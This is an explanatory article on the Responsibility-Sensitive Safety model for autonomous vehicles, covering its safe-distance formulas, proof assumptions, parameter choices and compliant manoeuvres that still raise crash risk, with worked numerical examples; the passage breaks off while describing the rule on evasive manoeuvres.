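# Formal safety standards for autonomous vehicles and the loopholes their conservative assumptions leave

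## How a formal definition of safe driving works

A formal safety standard for automated driving defines mathematically which situations are dangerous and what a car must do in them. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model published in 2017 by Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *ScenePilot* (2026), a paper on generating difficult test scenarios, still treats RSS as a widely adopted baseline. RSS makes assumptions about how quickly cars react, how hard they brake and how other road users behave, and its guarantees hold only when those assumptions are true.

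Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed RSS as an alternative to counting crashes over test miles. They put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and guess that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing that on the road would take about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. The test would also be weak, because a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has at least a 13 per cent chance of finishing the trial with none, which would make it indistinguishable from a car that never crashes. A formal proof doesn't require that mileage, but it does require someone to define what must be proved.

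### Never the cause of a crash

No one can prove that a car will never be in a crash. If a car is in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars close on all sides, and one of them swerves into it, no braking or steering will help. Cars end up in this position on any motorway with more than two lanes, so a rule forbidding it would, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark, keep a car from ever leaving the parking lot.

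Formal definitions of safe driving make a limited promise. The car being judged, which engineers call the ego vehicle, should never be part of the cause of a crash, and should drive carefully enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when doing anything that could hurt others. Human drivers meet that duty by preparing for what might be called a reasonable worst case, the most extreme behaviour they ought to be ready for, and ignoring anything beyond it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an independent introduction to the model of the same name, gives the example of a comet that strikes the car in front and stops it dead. The car behind will hit it, but nobody would hold that car responsible.

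Researchers outside Mobileye have also accepted the narrower promise. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that a car cannot guarantee absolute safety through its own behaviour alone. It adds that a separate line of research, which computes the areas other road users could reach, also excludes behaviour for which the other party alone would be to blame.

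Hasuo infers from this promise that a vehicle that follows the principles of RSS is not responsible for the accidents it is in. This matters commercially because manufacturers do not know where their liability for a driverless car ends, and he considers that uncertainty a serious obstacle to selling the cars. A company can therefore want a proof of compliance mainly to limit its liability rather than to prevent crashes.

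### Three kinds of vehicle safety

RSS covers only one way an automated car can be unsafe. The car industry already had ISO 26262, a standard for harm caused by malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller or a software bug. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that this standard is based on the assumption that a system will be safe if it works exactly as designed.

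A second standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. The inadequacy may be technical. For instance, if the training images contained too few people in yellow clothing, the car may fail to recognise a construction worker in a yellow jacket. The specification may also be incomplete because the engineers never wrote down what the car should do in some circumstance.

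RSS addresses unsafe decisions. A car with working hardware and bug-free software can detect another car correctly and still pull out two metres in front of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the absence of such decisions "nominal safety" and wrote that no standard for it existed.

RSS and SOTIF overlap. ISO 21448 covers driving behaviour and incomplete specifications, so a driving rule with a gap in it also falls under that standard. The RSS guarantee also depends on the other two kinds of safety being in place. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that if the sensors miss the car ahead, RSS cannot ensure that the ego vehicle will not hit it.

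### Five rules and their translation

RSS begins from five rules that a driving instructor might give:

1. Do not hit someone from behind. The follower leaves room to stop in case the car ahead brakes suddenly.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. Moving across needs enough room sideways as well as lengthwise.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. A green light confers priority, but it does not entitle a car to drive into another that is stuck in the junction.
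4. Be careful where visibility is limited. The concern is occlusion, anything that blocks the view of another road user, such as a parked van.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must. Mobileye accepts that this may mean swerving across a lane line.

"Recklessly" cannot be measured, and none of these sentences can be used in a proof as written. The mathematical version replaces them with a few defined terms.

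The *safe distance* is a gap large enough to avoid a collision if both cars stay within assumed limits. When one car follows another, the limits are the hardest the front car will brake, the hardest the rear car will accelerate, the weakest braking the rear car can be relied on to achieve, and its *response time*, which is how long it may take to start braking. For the sideways distance, the assumption is that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct.

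A *dangerous situation* exists only when the lengthwise and sideways gaps between two cars are both smaller than the safe distance. Cars side by side on a motorway are therefore not in danger while the sideways gap is large enough, and neither are cars in a queue while the lengthwise gap is large enough. The moment the second gap also becomes too small is the *danger threshold time*. From then on, the cars must follow a *proper response*, a set of limits on braking and acceleration. If they were approaching lengthwise, the car behind must brake. If they were drifting together sideways, they must stop drifting. Until the response time runs out, a car may still do anything within its acceleration limit, including speed up, because the safe distance allows for this.

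Hasuo describes these definitions as reducing the future to the present. Predicting whether a car will crash in ten seconds is hard, so the definitions rely on an easier check of whether the gap now exceeds a certain number of metres. If it does, they guarantee that at least one safe way out remains. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS treats each vehicle as a black box under a contract, so the proof doesn't depend on how the car works inside. This matters because much of the software in an automated car is too complicated to prove anything about. An engineer can let that software drive while a simple monitor checks the gaps and hands control to an equally simple braking program when a gap is about to become too small. The proof then has to cover only the monitor and the braking program.

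### Three aims that conflict

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their definitions to be *sound*, meaning they match how people judge careful driving; *useful*, meaning a car that follows them can get through traffic; and *efficiently verifiable*, meaning engineers can prove in practice that a given car obeys them.

The choice of numbers affects both soundness and usefulness. If the following car had to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, it would have to treat every car ahead as already stopped, and traffic would jam. If it assumes only gentle braking, traffic flows, but more drivers will brake harder than the model allows for. A *conservative assumption* is a pessimistic one that makes the ego vehicle keep more margin.

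No single following distance is right in all conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which Intel funded and an Intel employee co-wrote, points out that a kilometre between cars might be prudent on an icy hill but would be unacceptable on a warm summer day. It suggests dividing driving conditions into many small regions, each with its own values and its own proof. The uncertainty is then about whether the car has correctly recognised which region it is in. Seven years later, *VLM-CASE* (2026) still describes response times and braking values in formal safety models as parameters that designers fix in advance, and finds that no one set suits all conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values, because together they define what one driver may assume about another.

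Keeping the rules verifiable also restricts which duties RSS can impose. An action that looks safe now might lead, many steps later, to a crash that is the car's own fault, and nobody can check every possible future. RSS avoids this problem by considering the ego vehicle with each other car separately. Each pairing yields a limit on what the ego vehicle may do, and the ego vehicle obeys the strictest. This works only if the limits never contradict one another, so the basic duties leave out some sensible behaviour. For example, a driver with a tailgater behind and open road ahead might sensibly speed up a little. RSS does not make this a basic duty, because a car that had to speed up for the vehicle behind and brake for the vehicle in front could not do both. Rule 5 restores some of this behaviour, but only for manoeuvres that respect the car's basic duties to everyone else.

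### The proof and its assumptions

The central theorem of RSS is that no collisions occur if all cars comply at all times. The proof, by induction, shows that two cars begin safely and that every dangerous episode ends safely.

The proof that cars following these rules never collide starts with any two cars before either has moved, when the situation is not dangerous. They cannot collide without first entering a dangerous situation, because the longitudinal and lateral gaps must both become too small before both can vanish. If the situation becomes dangerous, the cars make their proper response. The safe distance is defined as at least the room this response uses in the worst case, so the episode ends without contact, either because the gap is safe again or because the cars have stopped closing on each other. The argument then repeats from the next moment that is not dangerous. Because a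 car's duties to different neighbours never conflict, the proof extends to all pairs at once.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the lengthwise part with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They also showed that if the safe distance were any shorter, some permitted behaviour would lead to a crash. They left the sideways part to future research.

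The theorem assumes a good deal:

- Every road user complies, all the time. Where something blocks the view, each must also drive so that others can rely on reasonable assumptions about it.
- The cars start from a situation that is not dangerous.
- No car accelerates or brakes harder than the assumed maximum. Any car that must brake begins within the response time and achieves at least the assumed minimum.
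- The minimum braking of the car behind is weaker than the maximum braking of the car in front.
- Each car knows the positions and speeds that go into the calculation.
- The road and the brakes stay as the calculation supposes until the manoeuvre is over.

The fourth item is needed, even though better brakes on the following car should help, because the original formula compares only where the two cars stop. Koopman and colleagues noticed that a follower with much better brakes could hit the leader partway through braking and still have a calculated stopping point behind the leader's. The original proof mentions the condition in passing, as an inequality, and Hasuo marks it as crucial. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula to cover the cases this condition excludes.

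They also list events that would break other assumptions on a real road: a boulder falls in front of the leading car and stops it faster than any brake could, the surface suddenly ices over, or the ego vehicle's brakes overheat and fade. These events are rare, but the first assumption on the list, that everyone follows the rules, is false every day. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) separates the mathematical part of the safety claim from the assumption about how vehicles behave, and warns that too strong an assumption may be false, which would threaten the value of the proof. Hasuo considers it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, because human drivers will break the rules.

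A weaker guarantee holds in mixed traffic. On a single lane, an ego vehicle that complies with RSS will not hit the car in front, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than the assumed maximum. The driver in front does not need to know about RSS. This guarantee is more relevant to a manufacturer, which controls only the ego vehicle.

### Compliant, lawful and safe

A manoeuvre is *compliant* if the formal definition permits it. In Hasuo's version, a car complies if, at every moment, either a safety condition holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the matching condition held. This requires a rule for every kind of situation, and he expects compiling a complete set to take enormous effort.

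*Lawful* means that traffic law permits the manoeuvre, which is separate from whether it complies with RSS. The swerve across a lane line that rule 5 requires may be illegal. Koopman and Widen also cite the recall in the United States of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The RSS distance rules would seem to allow this at an empty junction with a clear view, because there is no other car to keep a safe distance from, but it is still illegal.

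Neither word means *safe*. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and Koopman and Widen argue that even this is too narrow, because a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may cause a death without hitting anyone.

A *loophole* is a manoeuvre that complies with the definition but raises the risk of a crash. Loopholes are possible because a formal definition restricts a car little until a situation becomes dangerous. In the model that Strauss and Mitsch verified, a car at a safe distance may choose any acceleration within its limits. It may therefore accelerate as hard as it can towards the car in front, brake at the last permitted moment, and repeat this once the gap has reopened. Their proof shows that the car has no distance in reserve when it starts to brake. If the car in front then brakes slightly harder than the assumed maximum, or the road is slightly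 more slippery than assumed, the two cars can collide, whereas a more patient driver would have had metres to spare. Such a collision would not contradict the theorem, which applies only when its assumptions hold.

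## Following another car: how a cautious braking figure also permits hard braking

RSS sets a figure for the hardest braking by the car ahead that a following car must allow for. The same figure limits how hard the car ahead may brake. Raising it makes followers keep more distance, but it also lets the car ahead brake harder, even when the driver behind is a human who doesn't know about RSS.

### The safe-distance formula

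For two cars travelling the same way in one lane, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate the safe distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
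- $b_{\min}$ is the weakest braking the rear car may use once it responds.
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking the front car may use.
- The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

The formula describes one bad sequence of events. The front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ until it stops, covering the distance in the last term. The rear car accelerates for the whole response time, covering the distance in the first two terms, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ from its higher speed, covering the distance in the third term. The safe distance is the total distance the rear car travels minus the distance the front car travels.

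The formula needs to compare only the stopping points because $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$. If the two cars ever have equal speeds, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end. Hasuo reaches the same result by going through every possible sequence of which car is faster.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at the maximum rate of 8 m/s². In the first half second the rear car covers 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s. It then needs another 124 m to stop, for a total of 139.4 m. The front car stops in 56.3 m, so the safe distance is about 83 m.

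Only 15.4 m of this is distance covered during the response time. Another 11.5 m allows for the speed the rear car gains by accelerating during that time. The remaining 56 m comes from assuming that the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car at 4 m/s². *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) simplifies the RSS formula by giving both cars the same comfortable braking rate and leaving out the acceleration. At equal speeds the braking terms then cancel, leaving the distance travelled during the reaction delay plus a small standstill gap. With a half-second delay, that is 15 m plus the standstill gap, roughly a fifth of the RSS figure. This distance is enough only if the front car also brakes comfortably, or if the rear car can brake as hard as the front car does.

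### How large the numbers should be

If the maximum braking figure rises from 8 to 10 m/s², the front car stops in 45 m and the safe distance grows to about 94 m. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, gives 4 and 8 m/s² as a rule of thumb from German driving schools but notes that modern cars can reach 12. Using 12 m/s² as the maximum would increase the safe distance to about 102 m.

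If the formula sets no limit on how hard the car in front can brake, its last term vanishes and the required distance is 139 m, the same as behind a stationary car. With 5 m cars keeping 139 m apart at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 750 cars an hour. At 54 m, the usual German distance for that speed (half the speedometer reading in km/h, taken as metres), it carries about 1,800. A busy motorway would therefore lose more than half its capacity and soon jam.

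*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly points out that a car guaranteed never to hit the one in front, anywhere and at any time, would have to assume that the car in front has the best brakes of any vehicle in the world. According to the paper, the assumed maximum is likely to vary with what each society considers acceptable.

For two cars at 30 m/s, the several sets of published values in the table give quite different distances. One set comes from *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which uses parameters connected with UN Regulation 157, a rule for automated lane keeping. Its formula is similar but leaves out the acceleration and adds 2 m. The distances in the last column are calculated from the published values and do not appear in the sources.

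| Values | Response time (s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Minimum braking (m/s²) | Maximum braking (m/s²) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 83 |
| Hasuo's sample values | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 70 |
| Intel, ego vehicle | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 116 |
| Intel, other vehicles | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 182 |
| UN Regulation 157 parameters | 0.75 | none | 4 | 7 | 73 |

All of these are longer than the 54 m that German drivers usually leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, discussing obstacles hidden by the car in front, treat 45 m at this speed as more than motorway drivers normally keep. They expect robotic cars to brake more effectively than people and so to use a higher minimum braking rate, $b_{\min}$. Raising it from 4 to 7 m/s² in the first row cuts the distance from 83 m to 30 m.

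### The same limit as a permission

RSS also forbids the front car to brake harder than $b_{\max}$ while the gap behind it is too small. Later in the same paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say more generally that no car should ever exceed this limit, since drivers may assume that nobody does. The limit also applies to the evasive manoeuvres that rule 5 requires. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), which uses RSS to identify improper behaviour in simulated tests, lists the front car's braking limit among the rules. A front car that brakes harder than this has broken RSS and can be responsible for a resulting crash.

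The front car is almost unrestricted as long as it brakes below the limit, even when the gap behind it is unsafe. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes a front car braking fully until it stops, and then prescribes a response only for the rear car. Under these definitions, it doesn't matter whether the front car had a reason to brake.

Raising the limit from 8 to 10 m/s² therefore requires an automated car to keep another 11 m behind the car in front. It also allows the automated car to brake at 9 or 10 m/s² when it leads, which would previously have been a breach.

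Suppose a human driver follows an automated car at 30 m/s, 60 m behind. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², so stopping takes 109 m: 45 m while reacting and 64 m while braking. This example assumes constant braking and does not come from any of the sources.

- If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 56 m. The human uses up 53 m of the gap and stops with 7 m to spare.
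- If it brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 m. The human would need a gap of 64 m, and so hits the stationary car at about 28 km/h.

In this example, the crash happens when the leader brakes harder than about 9.1 m/s². A limit of 10 m/s² is a more conservative assumption for followers than a limit of 8, but it allows the leader to brake hard enough to cause the crash.

Under RSS, the human would still be responsible for following too closely. With Intel's values for other vehicles, the human should have been 182 m back even under the lower limit, and hardly anyone leaves that much room. The human in the example leaves two seconds, more than the German custom, and people might well blame a car that braked at full force for no reason. If so, the definition fails its designers' own test of soundness.

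An automated car may brake this hard by mistake, though it has little cause to on an empty road and its planning software will usually favour a comfortable ride. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a proposal for assisting human drivers, discusses emergency braking systems that detect a "ghost" vehicle. Some emergency systems brake at 1.5g, or nearly 15 m/s², and the paper acknowledges that someone may then hit the braking car from behind. That rate would exceed any of the limits in the table, but a false alarm that produced braking of 9 m/s² would comply with a limit of 10 m/s².

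### A lower limit for the ego vehicle

A good reply to this objection is that the braking rate followers must assume can differ from the rate the ego vehicle may use. The proof requires the front car to brake no harder than the assumed maximum, and gentler braking meets that condition. A regulator could require followers to allow for braking at 10 m/s² and forbid the ego vehicle to exceed 6 m/s² in ordinary driving. The human in the example would then need a gap of only 34 m and would stop with 26 m to spare.

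The ego vehicle's own guarantee towards the car ahead also still holds, as long as the limit on its braking isn't below $b_{\min}$. The safe distance already leaves enough room to stop at 4 m/s² behind any leader that brakes no harder than the assumed maximum, so a compliant vehicle that is only following another car never needs to brake at 8 or 10 m/s².

A car may need to brake harder than 6 m/s² when something outside the model happens, such as a boulder rolling onto the road. If it could never exceed that figure, it might hit an obstacle that it could have avoided. Koopman and colleagues point out that any built-in braking limit, if too strict, lengthens stopping distances and increases other collisions, including single-car crashes. A fixed limit of 6 m/s² would also be hard to reconcile with rule 5, the duty to avoid a crash where possible.

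A workable limit would probably have to allow harder braking only when the car needs it to avoid a collision. This would rule out braking hard for no reason, but it would not help with false alarms, because software that wrongly detects an obstacle will also wrongly calculate that the car needs to brake hard.

Intel's library has separate response times for the ego vehicle and for others, but Intel declined to use separate acceleration and braking values because other drivers do not know what the ego vehicle intends. If the ego vehicle kept a shorter distance because it planned to accelerate gently, it could enter the space that others are entitled to. This is a sound argument against using private intentions to shorten a gap, but not against a lower braking limit for the ego vehicle, which would leave every required gap unchanged.

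The software could accommodate such a limit. According to Intel's *ad::rss::world::RssDynamics Struct Reference*, the library stores acceleration, braking and response values for each object, so an engineer could enter different ones for the ego vehicle. Intel's *Design for Security* describes an output with lower and upper bounds on lengthwise acceleration, which could include a braking limit. But Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* states that the library issues no lengthwise response for the ego vehicle when it is in front and the gap is unsafe.

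Hasuo's version of RSS comes a little closer to limiting hard braking. He defines $b_{\min}$ as the hardest comfortable braking rate and the ego vehicle's proper response as braking at that rate, which he explicitly prefers to emergency braking. This fixes how hard the car brakes when responding to the vehicle ahead, but sets no limit at other times.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* sets the tested car's maximum braking at 6 m/s² and the other car's at 7. The 6 appears to be a cautious estimate of what the tested car's brakes can achieve. Although the lower figure resembles the proposed solution, the paper does not present it as a ban on braking harder when someone is behind. So the separate limit is possible in theory and in at least one piece of software, but neither the original RSS definitions nor Intel's suggested values include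 it.

### Response time works in both directions too

With the other values unchanged, raising the assumed response time from 0.5 to 1 second increases the safe distance from 83 m to 111 m. A longer response time also extends the period in which a car may keep accelerating after the situation has become dangerous. Intel confirms that its library allows this acceleration.

The response-time allowance is meant for slow reactions, but a car that reacts quickly can use it to accelerate. Suppose an automated car reacts in 0.2 seconds and the standard allows it 1 second. Both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 111 m apart, when the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. (These figures are again original arithmetic.) RSS permits the automated car to respond in either of two ways. If it starts braking at 4 m/s² as soon as it can, it stops with 38 m to spare. If it spends the whole second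 accelerating to 33 m/s and then brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the stopped leader at about 34 km/h.

Here too, the ego vehicle could follow a stricter rule than the one others rely on. It could keep the full 111 m and still be forbidden to accelerate once the gap became unsafe. The proof would still hold, since it covers every acceleration up to the maximum, including zero.

Intel considered a related change, shortening the required gap when the ego vehicle does not plan to accelerate. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 2 seconds, allowing for acceleration of 4 m/s² roughly doubles the required distance, from 40 m to about 80 m, while the German custom is 25 m. Intel rejected the idea because the library would need information about every unintended acceleration, such as on a downhill slope, and because a distance fixed by regulation would apply whether or not the car planned to accelerate.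 Banning acceleration while keeping the full gap would avoid the second objection, and on a slope it would only require the car to hold its speed.

Intel suggested assuming that a car accelerates only up to the speed limit. The library has a setting for the speed at which the assumed acceleration stops. If this is set to the speed limit, a car already travelling at the limit gets no extra distance for acceleration, which is reasonable only if the car does not go faster.

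### Braking earlier and more gently

In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer another way to protect the driver behind. They start from automatic emergency braking, which acts when the time to collision (the gap divided by the difference in speed) falls to a second or two. This measure can miss obvious danger because it doesn't account for the car in front braking. If a car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s, a system with a two-second threshold does nothing until they are 2 cm apart.

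Their alternative, automatic preventive braking, begins as soon as the RSS distance becomes unsafe. The system limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so the braking builds up steadily. Braking continues until the car stops, the gap is safe again or the driver switches it off. A false alarm does less harm because the driver behind sees the car slow gradually, so the designers can make the system more sensitive and use it at higher speeds.

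The RSS formula has to change to account for gradual braking. It replaces the response time and constant braking with the distance the car covers while braking builds up and then while it stays at $b_{\min}$. If braking grows by 2 m/s² each second up to 4 m/s², a car at 30 m/s takes two seconds to reach the full rate and covers 57 m in that time. It stops after 142 m, so the safe distance behind a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² is 86 m. This is only slightly more than the 83 m in the original example, but the new formula includes no delay before braking starts. Half a second at constant speed would raise the distance to about 101 m, so smoother braking requires a longer gap.

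Mobileye estimates in the paper that the system could eliminate about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes. This projection is based on what the company believes the sensors can do, and depends on failures in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations. By comparison, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that existing warning and braking systems reduce injury crashes of this type by 64 per cent.

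Early braking makes it less likely that the ego vehicle will have to brake hard, which helps any vehicle behind it. But the front car may still brake at $b_{\max}$ at any time, because this version requires it to keep its speed at or above what it would be if it had braked at that rate from the start.

### Friction, slopes and worn brakes

Whether a car can achieve the braking figure in a standard depends on its tyres and the road. Koopman and colleagues trace the problem to friction. The force available for braking is the friction coefficient, a measure of grip, multiplied by the force pressing the car onto the road. On level ground, ignoring aerodynamic downforce, the strongest possible braking is therefore the coefficient times gravity. Most cars are not designed to brake above 1g, but some materials have a coefficient above 1, so a strict proof could not assume a braking limit without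 also restricting which tyres people may use.

A slope reduces the force pressing the tyres onto the road and adds a pull downhill. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, typical of ice, and a downhill gradient of 10 per cent, the pull of gravity equals the available friction, so the brakes cannot slow the car. Tyres also have less grip left for braking when they are turning the car.

The car in front may brake better than expected because its owner has fitted different brakes or tyres, or even because its driver can press the pedal unusually hard. The ego vehicle may brake worse than expected because its brakes are worn, wet or overheated, or its tyres are cold or worn. Measurements of speed and distance also contain errors. Even on the same road, the two cars may have different grip. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car braking in snow on a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly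 to one side, has its wheels on ice.

They calculated safe distances for different combinations of road surface under the two cars, assuming that both were travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of 0.3g. With the ego vehicle on ice and the leader on a good surface, the safe distance was more than half a kilometre. They therefore propose varying the values with the conditions. They suggest that the car might test its brakes occasionally and switch to cautious values before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

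Different surfaces can also give the follower better braking than the leader, the case the original formula misses. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, but the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at no more than 5 m/s². The follower's calculated stopping point is well behind the leader's, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the follower gains 1 m on the leader during the half-second response and another 2.7 m before its speed drops to match, so it needs a gap of about 3.7 m. The correction by Koopman and colleagues calculates the gap when the cars' speeds are equal, which is when they are closest in such cases. *ScenePilot* adds a condition that the gap must never become negative while both cars are braking.

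### Values that change with the conditions

Some recent systems set the values while the car is driving. *VLM-CASE* calculates the ego vehicle's braking deceleration as the friction coefficient times gravity, up to the mechanical limit of the brakes. It also adds a distance for poor visibility, which grows with speed and is zero when visibility is perfect.

The safe distance still depends heavily on how hard the leader is assumed to brake. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the ego vehicle can brake at just under 2 m/s². At 30 m/s, with the response time and acceleration used earlier, the safe distance is 212 m if the leader can still brake at 8 m/s², but only 39 m if the leader is on the same surface. A designer will be tempted to use the shorter distance, but it can be too short, as the example of the cleared tyre track shows.

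*SafeCast* (2025), a traffic prediction system whose aims include reducing excessive caution, estimates RSS limits from recorded vehicle paths and uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on motorways. Recorded driving can show how hard people normally brake, but it is weaker evidence of how hard they might brake, because full emergency stops are rare and recordings may contain few or none. A maximum estimated this way could be too low when the ego vehicle is following another car, though it would be a sensible limit on the ego vehicle's own braking when it leads.

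*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) calculates what would happen if the leader braked suddenly, for a range of braking rates and for reaction times of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the human driver 60 m behind would need a gap of about 34, 49 or 64 m, depending on the reaction time, and so would crash only at 1.5 seconds. The method shows how much the result depends on the assumptions, but someone would still have to decide which of the results a car must be able to handle.

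Most of this work is about the gap in front of the ego vehicle, and RSS as Mobileye defined it does not require the front car to check the gap behind it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), which trains driving software by trial and error, also checks the gap to vehicles behind, and defines a safe gap as the room a follower needs if the leader brakes as hard as it can. A planner with that information could detect that the human driver 60 m back has too little room for a stop at 10 m/s², and could brake more gently when the road ahead allows it.

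## Cutting in: who must respond when a gap becomes too small

In a single lane, the car behind must always respond when the gap becomes too small. With several lanes, this rule would be unfair because a car can cut in and leave the driver behind it no room. RSS therefore also measures the sideways gap, and the order in which the two gaps became too small determines who must respond.

### The sideways safe distance

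Cars never hold a perfectly straight line, so RSS ignores slight weaving. It counts a car's sideways speed as zero if the car returns to its present position before straying more than half a set margin, μ.

The safe distance allows for both cars accelerating towards each other until they respond and then correcting, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require at least μ to remain at the end. For two cars that are not already moving apart, this gives

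$$d^{\,\text{lat}}_{\min} = \mu + \sum_{i=1,2}\left[u_i\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(u_i + a\rho)^2}{2b}\right]$$

where $u_i$ is the speed at which car $i$ is moving towards the other, $a$ is the strongest sideways acceleration allowed, $b$ is the weakest sideways braking allowed, and $\rho$ is the response time.

Intel suggests 0.2 m/s² for lateral acceleration, 0.8 m/s² for lateral braking and 10 cm for the margin, with response times of 1 second for the ego vehicle and 2 seconds for everyone else. Another car that is driving straight can drift 40 cm before it responds and 10 cm more while it corrects, for a total of 50 cm. The ego vehicle can drift a total of 12.5 cm. With the margin, the gap between the two cars must be about 73 cm. If the other car is already drifting inwards at 0.5 m/s, the gap must be 2.1 m.

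Intel worked backwards to these values from a 2 m wide car in a 3 m wide lane, which leaves 50 cm between the car and the line. If the values for acceleration and braking were equal, acceleration would have to stay below 0.1 m/s², and Intel estimated that a lane change would take almost 8 seconds. Making braking four times as strong as acceleration allows quicker lane changes in the same space.

A wider sideways margin can make overtaking impossible. *SafeCast* uses a margin of 1 m on motorways. With Intel's other values, that would raise the safe sideways distance to about 1.6 m, but two cars centred in adjacent 3 m lanes are only 1 m apart, so the gap would always be too small. A car approaching in the next lane to overtake would count as a car behind with too little room and would have to brake instead of passing.

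### The gap that became too small last

The required response depends on which gap became too small second, at the danger threshold time. If it was the lengthwise gap, the rear car must brake. If it was the sideways gap, the only duty is to stop drifting, so a car that is driving straight doesn't have to respond. Intel's library implements this by storing the last state that was not dangerous and checking which gap was still safe in it.

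Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, and another car is 20 m ahead in the next lane at 25 m/s. Both are centred in 3 m lanes. The other car starts to move across, gaining sideways speed at exactly 0.2 m/s², and its driver never looks back. With Intel's values the ego vehicle would need 133 m behind a car at that speed, so the lengthwise gap is too small from the start. (The figures in this example are original calculations from the published definitions.)

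| Time | Sideways gap | Lengthwise gap | Other car | Ego vehicle under the basic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 m | 20 m | Starts to move across | No duty |
| 0.5 s | 0.98 m | 17.5 m | Situation becomes dangerous; 2 s response time begins | Must not drift inwards after its own 1 s response time |
| 2.5 s | 0.38 m | 7.5 m | Must now brake sideways, and does not | Must not drift inwards |
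| 3.2 s | None | 4 m | In the ego vehicle's path | Must not drift inwards |
| 4 s | None | None | Struck from behind | Has complied throughout |

The danger threshold time comes when the other car has moved only 2 or 3 cm. The sideways gap was the second to become too small, so the basic rule, Definition 10 in the RSS paper, then limits only sideways movement. The ego vehicle can hold its speed, or even accelerate, and run into the other car with a speed difference of 18 km/h. The driver who cut in is to blame. Hasuo treats a reckless cut-in much as he treats the comet, as something the car behind is not responsible for.

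If the other car instead matches the ego vehicle's speed and settles 4 m in front, the basic rule never requires the ego vehicle to drop back. The situation has been dangerous continuously, so the danger threshold time is still the moment when the sideways gap became too small, and the ego vehicle still only has to avoid drifting.

Even a driver who complies can come very close to the ego vehicle. If the other car slows its sideways drift at 0.8 m/s² from 2.5 seconds on, it stops drifting with its side 28 cm over the line and 22 cm from the ego vehicle's path. It may stay there, and the ego vehicle may pass it.

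### The duty to evade

Rule 5, under which a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, is meant to cover the driver who has been cut up. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations, leaves this rule out because its researchers found it too vague to formalise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do give it a mathematical form, in three steps:

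- Definition 11 predicts the other car's movement by assuming that its present acceleration continues. If the car is slowing down, it slows until it stops.
- Definition 12 describes an evasive manoeuvre. Over a chosen planning time, it must avoid a collision with the predicted car and end in a situation that is no longer dangerous. It is legal if its first moment respects the ego vehicle's basic duties to everyone else, and if its acceleration and braking stay within the usual limits throughout.
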